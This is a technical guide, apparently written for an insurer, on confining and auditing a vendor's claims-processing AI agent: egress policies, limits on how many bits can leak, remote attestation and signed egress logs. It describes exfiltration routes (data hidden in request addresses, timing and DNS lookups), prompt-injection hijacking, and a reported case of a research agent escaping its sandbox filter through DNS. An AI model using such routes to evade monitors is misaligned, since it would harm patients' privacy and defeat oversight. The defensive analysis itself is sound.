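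| Medical-code lookup | Lookup tool | Read the entry for one code on the published list | One code and no free text | 5 requests |
| Name servers | None | None, because the supervisor resolves the names above | Nothing | 0 |
| Logging and telemetry services | None | None, because the supervisor keeps its own record of times, destinations, sizes and decisions | Nothing | 0 |
| Anything else | None | None. The supervisor refuses the attempt and records it | Nothing | 0 |

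Vendors' policies are more likely to lack the fourth column than any other. Without it, the insurer can confirm that the agent contacted only approved services, but has no agreed standard for judging whether the agent sent them too much data.

Some of the limits in this table are easier to enforce automatically than others. OpenShell's rules for ordinary web requests cover the method, the path and the values in the address, which is enough to confine the claim fetcher to one type of request. They don't check that an explanation stays under 500 characters, because the explanation is in the request body. The vendor needs another program outside the sandbox for such checks. The fixed-form tool that McKerchar proposes would work for the code lookup.

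Vercel lets its customers send selected requests through a proxy they control, which can remove sensitive fields from a request, record it or refuse it. The customer here would be the vendor, but the vendor could agree to use a proxy that the insurer runs. The insurer would then have its own record of those requests instead of relying on the vendor's. However, the insurer would have another system to maintain, and the agent would stop working whenever that system was down.

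### What a permitted connection can still carry

A destination rule limits where an agent can send data, but not what data it can send there. NVIDIA's documentation describes every allowed destination as a potential route for stolen data, to which the agent could send workspace files, credentials or its conversation history. NVIDIA's marketing suggests allowing read requests while blocking the write requests that an attacker could use to send data out. Write requests usually have room for more data, but an agent can also send data in the address of a read request.

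A permitted service may also pass data on, as in Tuttle's example of a trusted source of software packages that an attacker turns into a relay. Broad policy entries make this more likely. If the policy allows a whole cloud storage service instead of one folder on it, the agent can reach every other customer's storage there, including an attacker's. Filters can also be faulty. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let an agent send data to destinations that aren't on its approved list. The researchers who found the flaw said on 13 October that Vercel needed time to find a patch. No report of a fix seems to have followed, so a purchaser whose vendor uses the product should ask whether the flaw has been fixed.

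The supervisor can't recognise every harmful message, but it can limit how much information the messages carry. Suppose a request can take N different forms. A series of R requests can then take N^R forms, so the recipient can distinguish at most N^R different messages. In bits, the most the series can carry is

R × log2(N).

If each request can take only 256 forms, it carries at most 8 bits, and 1,000 requests carry at most 8,000 bits. A nine-digit identifier, such as a US Social Security number, takes about 29.9 bits because it has a billion possible values, so the 1,000 requests could reveal at most 267 such numbers. This limit holds however an attacker encodes the data, and the supervisor doesn't have to guess which requests are suspicious.

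The limit is accurate only if N includes every choice open to the sender, including timing. If the recipient can distinguish four different delays before each request, N rises from 256 to 1,024, and the limit for 1,000 requests rises from 8,000 to 10,000 bits. A supervisor can remove the choice of timing by releasing requests at fixed intervals.

The number of bits also says little about harm. Whether a particular person has a particular illness is a single bit.

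### Applying the limit to the insurer's agent

Suppose the published list has 65,000 medical codes. Ignoring timing, each lookup can then carry at most about 16 bits. If the service instead accepted 2,000 characters of free text, chosen from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, one request could carry about 13,100 bits, roughly 800 times as much. Replacing free text with a fixed form therefore reduces how much data an agent can send far more than any plausible limit on the number of requests would.

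At five lookups per claim, the limit is 80 bits. That is still enough for a patient's nine-digit identifier and a diagnosis code, so the policy can't guarantee that nothing about that patient will leak. Across 40,000 claims, the total is 3.2 million bits, enough for about 107,000 identifiers.

However, an attacker could reach that total only by hijacking the agent on every claim. With a new VM for each claim and no notes carried over, a hostile sentence in one claim can affect only that claim's five lookups, and the agent has only that claim's data to send. In a single long-running sandbox, the same sentence could give an attacker control of every later lookup and access to every later file. The protection from a request limit therefore depends on the isolation between jobs. An attacker would also have to see what arrives at the lookup service, which is a good reason to choose one that keeps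 few logs and has few subcontractors.

The vendor could remove the connection. A published list of 65,000 codes is small enough to copy into the sandbox, where the agent can search it without contacting anyone. The vendor would have to install each new edition, but that is little work for eliminating a route by which data could leave. For every line of the policy, the insurer should ask whether the connection can be removed before it negotiates limits.

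Limiting how many bits the agent can send doesn't help with the call to the model, because the agent needs to send the whole claim. The insurer can instead replace the patient's name, address and policy number with a random reference before it releases the file, since checking a billing code rarely requires them. This lowers the risk, but free-text notes may still identify someone.

The vendor could also run a model on its own machines, so claims never go to an outside provider. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent any AI agent traffic* (2026) presents OpenShell's model route as a way to keep such traffic within a boundary the customer sets. The vendor might have to accept a less capable model, and the insurer would need to trust the vendor's machines with the full text of every claim. If claims go to an outside provider, the insurer needs evidence about that provider's machines and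 retention practices, because rules at the edge of the vendor's sandbox can't control either.

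## What does remote attestation prove about the machine an agent runs on?

The insurer has a description of the sandbox and a written egress policy, but only the vendor's word that the machine handling its claims matches them. Remote attestation can provide evidence for part of what the vendor says. For a confidential VM, a valid attestation report is meant to show that a genuine processor started the VM with a particular set of software and keeps the VM's memory encrypted. It doesn't show whether the software is any good or what the agent later did with the claims.

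### The procedure, step by step

RFC 9334, the IETF's attestation architecture, gives names to the parties involved. Five of its roles matter to a purchaser.

| Role | What it does | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The vendor's confidential VM |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | AMD, if the VM runs on an AMD processor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that a good machine should report | The vendor, or someone who has built the published code |
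| Verifier | Checks the evidence against those values | Software that the insurer runs, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The insurer's key server, which holds the key to the encrypted claim files |

The document is informational and doesn't define a message format, so a vendor's claim to follow it tells the insurer little about the security of a product. The details depend on the hardware. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain AMD's technology for confidential VMs, in which a check runs roughly as follows:

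1. When the VM starts, a separate security processor on the AMD chip computes a hash of the VM's initial contents. This hash is the measurement. Changing one byte of the contents produces a completely different hash.
2. The verifier sends the VM a nonce, a random value that nobody could have predicted.
3. The security processor puts the nonce, the measurement and its own firmware version into a report. It signs the report with a key derived from fuses that AMD set when it made the chip. The machine's operator is meant to have no way of reading this key.
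4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to AMD's public root certificate. If every link holds, the report came from a genuine AMD chip and nobody has altered it.
5. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurement matches the reference value. It also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging features, which could expose the VM's memory, are off.
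6. The verifier passes its result to the insurer's key server. Only after a pass does the server release the key that decrypts the claim files.

The vendor can therefore store the 40,000 encrypted files in advance without being able to read them. If a check fails, the VM can't decrypt them.

The nonce prevents a vendor from replaying an old report, but it shows only that the signature is new. According to the IETF document, a machine may have generated the signed values long before it signed them. On AMD's hardware, the measurement describes the VM at launch, so a newly signed report may describe the VM as it was three weeks earlier.

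RFC 9334 describes two ways to have the evidence checked. In the background-check model, the VM sends its evidence to the insurer, which forwards it to a verifier it trusts. In the passport model, the VM sends its evidence to a verifier and then presents the signed result to the insurer. A vendor can reuse that result with many customers, but it can go out of date before it is used, so the insurer needs to know how long it stays valid. With the background-check model, the insurer can issue its own fresh challenge and run the verifier itself.

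### Where the reference value comes from

A measurement is meaningless until someone matches it to known software. Asad and his co-authors describe it as "identity, not behavior", because a VM running software with a back door still produces a valid report of that software. The insurer needs a reference value that doesn't come from the machine it is checking, and a reason to trust the software that value identifies.

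The insurer can most easily get the expected hash from the vendor. The check then shows whether the software has changed since the vendor sent the hash, which helps catch tampering by an intruder or a careless update. It doesn't show what the software does. In effect, the insurer has the vendor's self-attestation about the code, plus confirmation from the hardware that the machine started with that code.

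Published source code is much more useful if its build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bytes and therefore the same measurement. The insurer, or a specialist it hires, can then read the source, build it and compute the reference value independently. Without a reproducible build, nobody can confirm that the running program came from the published source.

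A vendor with trade secrets doesn't have to publish everything. The insurer has most reason to inspect the supervisor, the egress policy and the software that starts them. The agent's prompts can stay private if the agent runs in a separate VM whose only exit is through that supervisor. Alternatively, an outside reviewer could build the private code under a confidentiality agreement and sign the resulting measurement, but the insurer would then be relying on the reviewer.

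Some of the measured software may come from the cloud company. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, requests for a reproducible build of Google Cloud's VM firmware were unsuccessful because Google compiles its own version with proprietary tools. If an agent runs on such a cloud, the buyer has to trust the cloud company for part of the measurement, even if the vendor publishes all of its own code.

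The insurer should also check what the measurement leaves out. If the supervisor downloads its egress policy after the VM has started, the measurement would be the same for any policy. The policy needs to be part of the measured image, or the supervisor needs to add the policy's hash to the signed evidence.

Every new version of the supervisor has a new measurement, so a vendor that updates weekly gives the insurer 52 values a year to approve. If the insurer approves them all without review, it is again trusting the vendor's hash.

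### Tying the report to the connection

A valid report is of little use if the claim files go to a different machine. In a relay attack, an attacker's machine passes the insurer's challenge to a genuine confidential VM, returns the VM's valid report, and then receives the claim files in the VM's place.

In the usual defence, the VM first creates a pair of encryption keys in its protected memory. The private key stays there, and the VM puts a hash of the public key in the signed report. The insurer then sends data only over a connection that uses this public key. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, requires the insurer's software to reject the connection if its public key doesn't match the hash in the report.

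Ordinary network equipment can break this link. Many hosted services sit behind a load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines and often decrypts them on the way. When it does, the insurer's connection uses the load balancer's key instead of the VM's. The MITRE draft estimates that such equipment affects most real deployments. To preserve the link, a vendor can use a load balancer that forwards connections without decrypting them, or add a second layer of encryption that only the VM can remove.

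Even a report that includes the right key may not prove that a connection reaches the attested machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard encryption for web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection, and none prevented relaying. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

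The MITRE draft, published two months earlier, cites formal proofs that some methods which send the report while the connection is being set up are vulnerable to relaying, and it treats sending the report afterwards as secure. The insurer should therefore ask which exact method the vendor uses and whether a published analysis covers it, because "the report is bound to the connection" is too vague an answer.

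### Checking again while the agent runs

Most attestation happens once, when a VM starts or a client connects. MITRE's public review draft (version 0.9.6, May 2026), written with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, proposes repeated checks. The draft specifies a design but does not report any tests of it, and it sorts the evidence into three layers.

| Layer | Question | Main evidence | When | Verdicts |
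|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with known-good firmware? | The signed hardware report, firmware versions and debug setting | Mainly at the start | Pass or fail |
| Image | Is the loaded software exactly what someone approved? | Hashes and signatures of the operating system, containers and settings files | At the start, and when containers start or change | Pass or fail |
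| Runtime | Has the system stayed as expected since then? | The state of the kernel, newly started programs and outbound connections | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

A vendor can adopt the platform layer alone, which the draft calls the "Hardware" profile. A vendor's claim that "we support attestation" may therefore mean only that a genuine TEE is running some software. The insurer needs at least the image layer to identify that software.

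To adapt the image layer to AI, the draft recommends hashing the files that hold an agent's system prompt and filter rules, so that changes to either can be detected. Files of model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take too long to hash at every start, so the draft relies on a form of encryption that detects changes when the machine decrypts them. It also warns that measurements may miss scripts loaded during a run, which is a significant gap for an agent that writes its own scripts.

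The runtime layer comes closest to an egress attestation. Software inside the VM checks each attempted outbound connection against an allowlist of permitted destinations and reports any that don't match. It doesn't inspect what the connections carry, so data hidden in a permitted request passes unnoticed. Data hidden in name lookups does too, unless the operator adds an optional check. According to the draft, attestation of infrastructure can't address prompt injection.

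The "alert" verdict lets an operator log unexpected behaviour without withdrawing the machine's access while working out what is normal. As with OpenShell's logging mode, the insurer should confirm that the vendor has switched to enforcement before real claims arrive.

The connection filter runs inside the confidential VM, so the cloud operator can't change it the way it could change a supervisor on the host. However, according to the draft, an attacker with enough privilege inside the VM can redirect parts of the kernel without altering the structures that basic monitoring checks. If the agent can run code, its supervisor should run in a separate confidential VM.

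The draft also puts the software that evaluates the evidence inside or next to the protected area, and this software sends out only a signed verdict. This keeps the vendor's internal details private, but the insurer can't see why the evidence passed. If the software is misconfigured, it could sign false passes, so the draft recommends adding a hash of its rules to the evidence. The insurer should ask for the rules as well as the hash.

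### Who stands behind the signature

The insurer may check the hardware's signature directly or accept another company's word for it. The MITRE draft defines three types of trust anchor, meaning the authority at which the checking ends:

- **Type A, silicon-rooted.** The certificates lead directly to the chip maker's public root, and the insurer relies on no online service to check them.
- **Type B, provider-mediated.** The cloud company checks some of the evidence and usually gives the insurer a signed token with the result.
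- **Type C, vendor-service-mediated.** The chip maker runs an online service that issues the signed result. ("Vendor" here means the hardware vendor.)

One machine can use several types, such as type A for its main processor and type C for its graphics processor. The draft doesn't rank the types, on the grounds that customers have different reasons for distrust. That is generally sensible, but an insurer that pays for a confidential VM because it doesn't trust the cloud company shouldn't accept that company's token as proof. The draft suggests accepting only type A for highly regulated work in which the cloud company can't be a trusted party.

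### How much can leave between two checks

The draft's 60-second default sounds frequent, but a network connection can carry a great deal in that time. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, the amount is

100 megabits per second × 60 seconds = 6,000 megabits = 750 megabytes.

If a claim file is 50 kilobytes, 750 megabytes is 15,000 claims. The draft also recommends treating a machine as failed if it stays silent for two intervals. An attacker who stops the reports could therefore have two minutes, enough to take 1.5 gigabytes, or 30,000 claims. Checking every second would reduce the exposure to 12.5 megabytes, which is still 250 claims.

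If an agent uses a new VM for each claim, the runtime check might never happen, because a claim takes only seconds and the first check comes after 60. Such a VM depends on the check at startup and on the supervisor's egress policy. Repeated checks suit machines that run for days, most obviously the supervisor's own.

The draft recommends withdrawing a machine's keys after a failed check and replacing the machine instead of repairing it. Withdrawing the keys stops the machine from opening more files but doesn't bring back data that has already left, so detection can't replace blocking. If a supervisor refuses a connection to an unlisted destination, no data goes there, however long the interval between checks.

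### An experiment with attested guardrails

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls and blocks those that break a rule. The supervisor is a guardrail for network traffic. Users of a hosted agent normally can't tell whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets them check.

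The researchers placed an open-source guardrail and a small wrapper program in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which measured both at startup. The wrapper then loaded the developer's private agent and passed all its inputs and outputs through the guardrail. With each reply, the enclave could sign a document containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. A user could build the published code, compare its measurement with the signed one and confirm that the guardrail had handled the reply, without seeing the agent's prompts.

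The team tried the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims against web searches. To test the proof, they changed a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's reply in 100. Verification detected every change, which is good evidence that the team connected the hashes and signatures correctly. The trials provide little evidence of how well the design would resist a skilled attacker, because none of the 210 attacked the enclave or tried to trick the guardrail.

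Running inside the enclave made replies and guardrail checks 25 to 38% slower. In one test, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing each attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. Producing one for each of the insurer's 40,000 claims would add about 65 minutes of machine time in total.

Running the guardrail in an enclave cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. Most of the comparison is between a mid-sized machine and a very small one, because the enclave needs enough memory for the guardrail's entire software environment. A vendor that already rents larger machines would see a smaller increase. One machine at the higher price costs about $138 for a 30-day month, so cost is a weak reason to refuse attestation for medical claims.

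Jin and his co-authors warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. In their results, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a signed document would also prove that it ran on the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail and design an agent to get past it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail altogether, so the researchers suggest loading only prompts, not programs, after the measurement.

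The design would suit the insurer's egress policy better than it suits content filtering, because checking whether a destination is on a list gives an exact answer, while deciding whether a text is unsafe takes judgment. If the vendor put its supervisor and policy in the measured code, and all traffic had to pass through them, the insurer would have evidence of what the agent could reach. The insurer would still need signed records of the agent's connections to know what it did reach.

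However, two assumptions in the experiment don't fit the insurer's case. The researchers allowed the developer to see users' messages and the agent's replies, so the system proves that a program ran but doesn't hide this data from the vendor. They also trusted AWS to measure the code and protect the signing keys, so the design offers no protection from AWS itself.

### A service that customers can verify

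Calls to the model are the largest route by which data must leave the insurer's systems, and some model providers now offer attestation for them. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs Cohere's models on confidential VMs with protected graphics processors. The customer runs a proxy that checks the service before sending it any text.

On AMD machines, the proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it on the customer's own computer. An NVIDIA service checks the graphics processor. In MITRE's terms, the main processor has a type A anchor and the graphics processor has a type C. On machines with TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. On either kind of machine, the proxy refuses to connect if a check fails.

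The service binds its encryption key to the attestation evidence, and the proxy encrypts each request so that only an attested VM can read it. Load balancers handle only encrypted text. Every reply comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check.

Cohere says that the code is open and reproducible, so a customer can rebuild it and compare the measurements. A reviewer can also look for code that stores requests, which could help show what a model provider keeps. But the proxy accepts new reference values if they have a valid signature from the release process, so the customer is trusting that process unless someone rebuilds and reads each release.

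For the insurer, it also matters who runs the proxy. If the vendor runs it on an ordinary machine, the vendor can read every claim before encryption, and the insurer has to trust the vendor that the agent uses the proxy. The insurer could run the proxy itself, or require the vendor to put it in the same measured VM as the supervisor. Cohere's attestation covers the model and the machines that run it, but not the agent's other tools, the claims database or the medical-code lookup.

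### What a valid report leaves unproven

Attestation can't show that the measured code is correct. A supervisor with a faulty filter produces a report just as valid as one with a working filter. Publishing the code helps reveal such faults only if someone competent reads it.

An attestation report also cannot show that an agent behaves honestly. Malicious text in a claim file can hijack the agent without changing the measured software. A dishonest vendor could also copy claims to another machine that never produces a report. Releasing the decryption key only to the attested VM makes this harder, if the measured code cannot export the key or the decrypted files. Forough and colleagues find no established framework that jointly secures an agent's memory services, tools and links to other agents.

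An intruder who breaks into a VM after it starts doesn't change its launch measurement, so the next attestation report looks the same. Asad and colleagues explain that the cloud operator can still stop the VM at any time and may learn something about the data from the timing of the VM's work.

Researchers have also shown that someone with brief physical access to a server can defeat these protections on current Intel and AMD processors, and in some cases forge attestation reports. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a forgery on Intel TDX. According to SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors is also exposed because it relies on the main processor's confidential VM. These attacks contradict the claim that secure enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*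 repeats from a company that sells custody of digital assets.

AMD and Intel both exclude physical attacks from what their products promise to resist. After an attack was disclosed in October 2025, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, and Intel kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). However, Asad and his co-authors report that AMD's current firmware checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and includes the result in attestation reports. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that removing a major cause of the 2025 attacks requires changes to the processor's encryption engine, so software updates alone won't be enough.

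Chip makers do repair flaws that software can exploit. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company issues updated components, and customers can then use attestation to check that a machine has them. Google reviewed TDX in 2025 and found vulnerabilities that Intel says it has fixed. But attestation can be wrong until a fix arrives. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP that let attackers forge attestation reports without physical access. The insurer should set a minimum firmware version, raise it after each relevant fix, and ask what the vendor does while a known flaw has no fix.

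The practical defence against physical attacks is a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in cloud companies' data centres are harder to attack because an attacker has to reach the hardware. The insurer therefore still relies on the cloud company for locks and staff checks, even if it bought a confidential VM to avoid relying on that company's software.

A standard attestation report doesn't show where a machine is, so a valid one could come from a server in someone's garage. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. Flashbots, which runs several services on TDX machines, presents this as a response to physical attacks and has designed its own protocol, which adds evidence from the data centre's operator. With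 either, the insurer could reject reports from machines outside the data centres it has approved, but it would still depend on the operator to prevent intruders and staff from tampering with the hardware.

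## How can a vendor prove which connections an agent made?

An attestation report describes the software a machine started with, not what the machine did afterward. To show where an agent sent data, a vendor needs a signed egress record, a tamper-evident log that records decisions about outbound connections and can be verified by someone outside the company. Any supervisor can write a log, but it is harder to give the insurer a reason to believe it, because a hijacked agent may try to hide a connection and the vendor may prefer to hide an embarrassing one.

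### What makes a log credible to an outsider

Five properties matter most:

1. **The agent can't reach the signer.** If the signing key is inside the sandbox, an attacker who controls the sandbox can sign anything.
2. **Every exit passes the recorder.** A connection that goes round the recorder leaves no entry.
3. **Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it.** A later change or deletion then breaks the chain.
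4. **Someone outside the vendor's control holds the latest hash.** This is called anchoring. Without it, the vendor can rewrite the whole log.
5. **A connection waits until its record exists.** Nobody can undo a connection, but an attacker may be able to stop a record that the system hasn't yet written.

The vendor usually runs the signer, so it can falsify records even if the signer is kept separate from the agent. Anchoring prevents this only for entries that the vendor's software has already written.

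### Three entries from the insurer's run

Suppose a claim file contains a hostile sentence, and the supervisor writes the entries below while the agent works on the file. All the values are invented. The hashes are shortened to four characters from the 64 in a full SHA-256 hash, the usual kind.

| Entry | Time | Program | Destination | Bytes sent | Decision | Policy | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
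| 7101 | 09:14:03 | Agent program | Model provider | 52,400 | Allowed | Version 3 | 5e07 | a41c |
| 7102 | 09:14:06 | Unknown script | Unlisted address | 0 | Refused | Version 3 | a41c | 93d2 |
| 7103 | 09:14:07 | Agent program | Model provider | 53,100 | Allowed | Version 3 | 93d2 | 1fb8 |

The supervisor calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

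The last hash, 1fb8, therefore depends on every earlier entry. Suppose an outside party receives 1fb8 a moment after the supervisor calculates it. The vendor then wants to delete entry 7102, because it records a refused connection to an unknown address, which suggests prompt injection.

| What the vendor does | What the insurer finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the destination in entry 7102 | The contents no longer produce the hash 93d2 |
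| Deletes entry 7102 | The numbering has a gap, and entry 7103 refers to a hash that no entry has |
| Deletes entry 7102, renumbers the rest and recalculates the hashes | The log is consistent, but its last hash isn't 1fb8 |
| Cuts off the log after entry 7101 | The remaining entries are consistent, but none of them has the hash 1fb8 |
| Never writes entry 7102 in the first place | Nothing |

The chain alone exposes the first two changes. The insurer needs the outside copy to detect that the vendor has cut off the end of the log. It also needs that copy to detect recalculated hashes, unless the vendor lacks the key needed to sign the altered entries. Neither the chain nor the outside copy can reveal a connection that was never logged.

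The outside copy has to be recent. If the vendor sends a hash only once a day, it has up to a day to rewrite the log. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that anchors its records every two seconds by default. The system also writes a heartbeat entry every ten seconds when nothing else happens, so that a verifier can tell an idle agent from a recorder that has stopped.

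Airlock's outside party is Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries and never changes or removes old ones. Several of Airlock's designers work at Microsoft. If the vendor rents its machines from Microsoft, the ledger is independent of the vendor but not of the cloud operator.

The insurer could hold the hashes itself. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so receiving one every two seconds would add up to about 1.4 megabytes a day. However, a hash can only show that a record is missing or altered. Airlock also copies the records into the ledger, as far as they fit, so their contents can survive if someone deletes the originals.

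### Why a complete log needs a sandbox with no other exit

Zhao proves that signing a log cannot show that it is complete. Two runs could be identical except that one makes a forbidden connection, which the vendor's software leaves out of the log. The vendor would then hand over the same entries for both runs. Checks of the signatures, hashes and outside copies would pass in both cases, so they can't show whether the forbidden connection was made.

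A single genuine log entry for a forbidden connection disproves a vendor's claim that its agent contacted only approved destinations. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires independent records that would have shown any forbidden connection.

Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

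An outside recorder still misses traffic that bypasses it. *Tracekit Box* cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by hiding its messages in name lookups. The sandbox's network filter didn't cover lookups, so a log kept by that filter could have had a perfect hash chain and still contained no record of the chatbot.

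Tracekit Box removes such routes by giving the agent's virtual machine (VM) no network card. The VM can't make name lookups, and all its traffic has to pass through a program on the host. If the program records everything it lets through, the log covers every network connection. But the insurer can't tell from an exported log alone whether it came from such a VM. An attestation report covering the recorder and the sandbox could provide that evidence.

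A recorder can also fail. *Tracekit Box* points out that if entries can disappear silently, a reader can't tell whether an event didn't happen or wasn't recorded. The paper's system refuses all new commands and connections when the signer stops responding. If it can't store an essential record, it stops the VM and adds an entry stating how many records were lost. An operator can start the system in a mode that records nothing, so the insurer should ask whether the vendor's product has a similar setting.

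The claim that an agent has "no other exit" is never quite absolute. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent working with a dishonest host could signal to it through the timing of certain hardware operations. This matters much less to the insurer than an open route for name lookups, because the attacker would need to control both the agent and the host.

### Where four research systems put the recorder

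The table compares four of the systems that researchers have built to record what agents do: Airlock, Tracekit Box, Omega (from Bodea and colleagues) and Li and colleagues' system for supercomputers.

| System | Where the recorder runs | When it records a connection | Outside anchor | Who could still falsify new entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlock (November 2026) | In a second confidential VM | Before a new HTTPS connection opens | Microsoft's ledger | Someone who takes over the second VM |
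| Tracekit Box (October 2026) | On the host, outside the agent's VM | Before the connection opens | An optional witness, absent from the tests | The host's administrators |
| Omega (December 2025) | In a more privileged part of the agents' own confidential VM | It checks the action first and writes log entries in batches | None described | Someone who takes over that part of the VM |
| Supercomputing system (November 2026) | On the agent's machine, partly in its kernel | Within about a second | None described | Someone who controls the kernel or the collecting program |

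A supervisor that runs on the host is safe from the agent but not from the machine's operator. Airlock addresses this by running the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential VMs. The agent's VM has no usable network or storage device of its own, and the hardware's firmware stops it from sharing memory with the host. All the agent's files and connections come through the supervisor's VM, which runs an adapted version of NVIDIA's OpenShell.

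The first entry in Airlock's log is the supervisor's attestation report, which identifies the key used to write later entries. A verifier can therefore link the log to particular software. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor's VM, the records already in the ledger stay intact, but nothing written afterwards is trustworthy. The attacker could also erase the last few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests, because these go ahead before the ledger records them. New HTTPS connections must wait for the ledger, so none can go unrecorded.

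Tracekit Box protects the record well from the agent but poorly from the vendor. Its signer must run on the same host as the program that controls outbound connections. In the simplest setup, any program running under the signer's user account could forge an entry. If the signer had its own account, the host's administrators could still forge one. A witness on another machine can countersign the log at intervals, which would expose later rewriting but not an entry that was false from the start. All the records that *Tracekit Box* reports come from the simplest setup, with no witness. Such a record would give the insurer a self-attestation from the vendor that the agent couldn't have forged.

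Omega runs many agents in one confidential VM, which saves memory and start-up time. It uses the processor's privilege levels to isolate the agents from the software that supervises them. That software checks each tool call and each message between agents, including details such as a file name or an amount of money, and returns the relevant part of its log with each result. The insurer would learn more from this log than from a list of connections. However, a flaw in the shared software could expose every agent in the VM.

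The supercomputing system watches system calls from inside the kernel. It records which files an agent opens, which programs it starts, where it connects and how many bytes it reads and writes. Every second, a collecting program signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with limits set for the job. The verifier can have a job slowed, suspended or stopped. It also compares agents with one another, so it can notice when one agent writes a file that another picks up and sends out. (Its authors call it AEGIS, but it is not the AEGIS of Yuan, Su and Zhao.)

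This monitor, like a supervisor placed beside the agent, is vulnerable to code that gains administrator rights on the machine. Li and colleagues accept part of this risk, since their system depends on an uncompromised kernel and collector. The insurer should treat a recorder at the exits as the main evidence of connections, and a monitor inside the sandbox as a useful addition.

### What the researchers tested

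None of the four systems has faced a capable agent that was trying to escape or falsify its record, so the tests are good evidence that the designs can work but much weaker evidence that they would withstand an attack.

Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but its maker, Cygnux Labs, designed and ran them. In one, the agent's VM had only an internal network interface. In others, the system held a connection to an unlisted site, refused to contact the cloud's management service, and blocked a credential's placeholder when it appeared in the wrong part of a request. The final check exported a log and verified it. Each check covers one typical case, and the whole set takes under 30 seconds.

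The maker also fed large amounts of malformed input to the parts that read data from the agent, and found and fixed nine faults. The most serious could have let a request carry a real credential to another site while the log listed only the approved one. That entry's signature and hash chain would still have been valid, so a signed record can be wrong without tampering if the recorder misreads a request.

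Bodea and colleagues tested Omega's policies against five types of attack, including data theft, repeated purchases and access to forbidden files. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies meant to stop them, and the agents used simulated tools, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem. For one type of attack, an altered money transfer, the policy worked by asking the user for confirmation, which the insurer can't rely on for 40,000 claims processed without anyone watching.

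Blocking an attack doesn't ensure that the agent's work is correct, either. With the strongest model in the Omega tests, the agent made the right tool call 99% of the time in normal use. This fell to 71.2% when the model's context contained a malicious prompt, and the policy raised it only to 81%. An insurer could receive a clean egress record from the vendor and still get wrong findings. The Omega prototype also lacked the isolation between privilege levels that the design relies on, so the tests didn't measure how well that isolation works.

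The supercomputing system detected all four attack types in three trials each, typically about half a second after the attack began. Only 50 to 519 bytes had left by then, but the test attacks involved very little data. On the 100-megabit connection from the earlier example, an attacker could send 6.25 megabytes in half a second, or about 125 claim files of 50 kilobytes. The system detects and contains a violation but doesn't prevent its first step. It raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, which is too few to predict how often it would interrupt a large job.

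No commercial processor with the hardware features Airlock needs was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a small Radxa development board that imitates those features in software. They supported its security with a written analysis. Extending the design to the Intel and AMD processors common in data centres would need those companies' cooperation, so few vendors could offer Airlock soon.

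### What recording costs

In Airlock, throughput on the internal link between the agent and its supervisor is 51 to 70% lower than between two programs exchanging data inside one VM. Even the slowest result was 4.1 gigabits per second, fast enough to move a 50-kilobyte claim in about 0.1 milliseconds.

The effect on complete tasks was much smaller because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. In 12 tasks run six times each, the average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Recording to the outside ledger raised the average another 4%, to 95.0 seconds. These percentages are rough because the board only approximates the real hardware.

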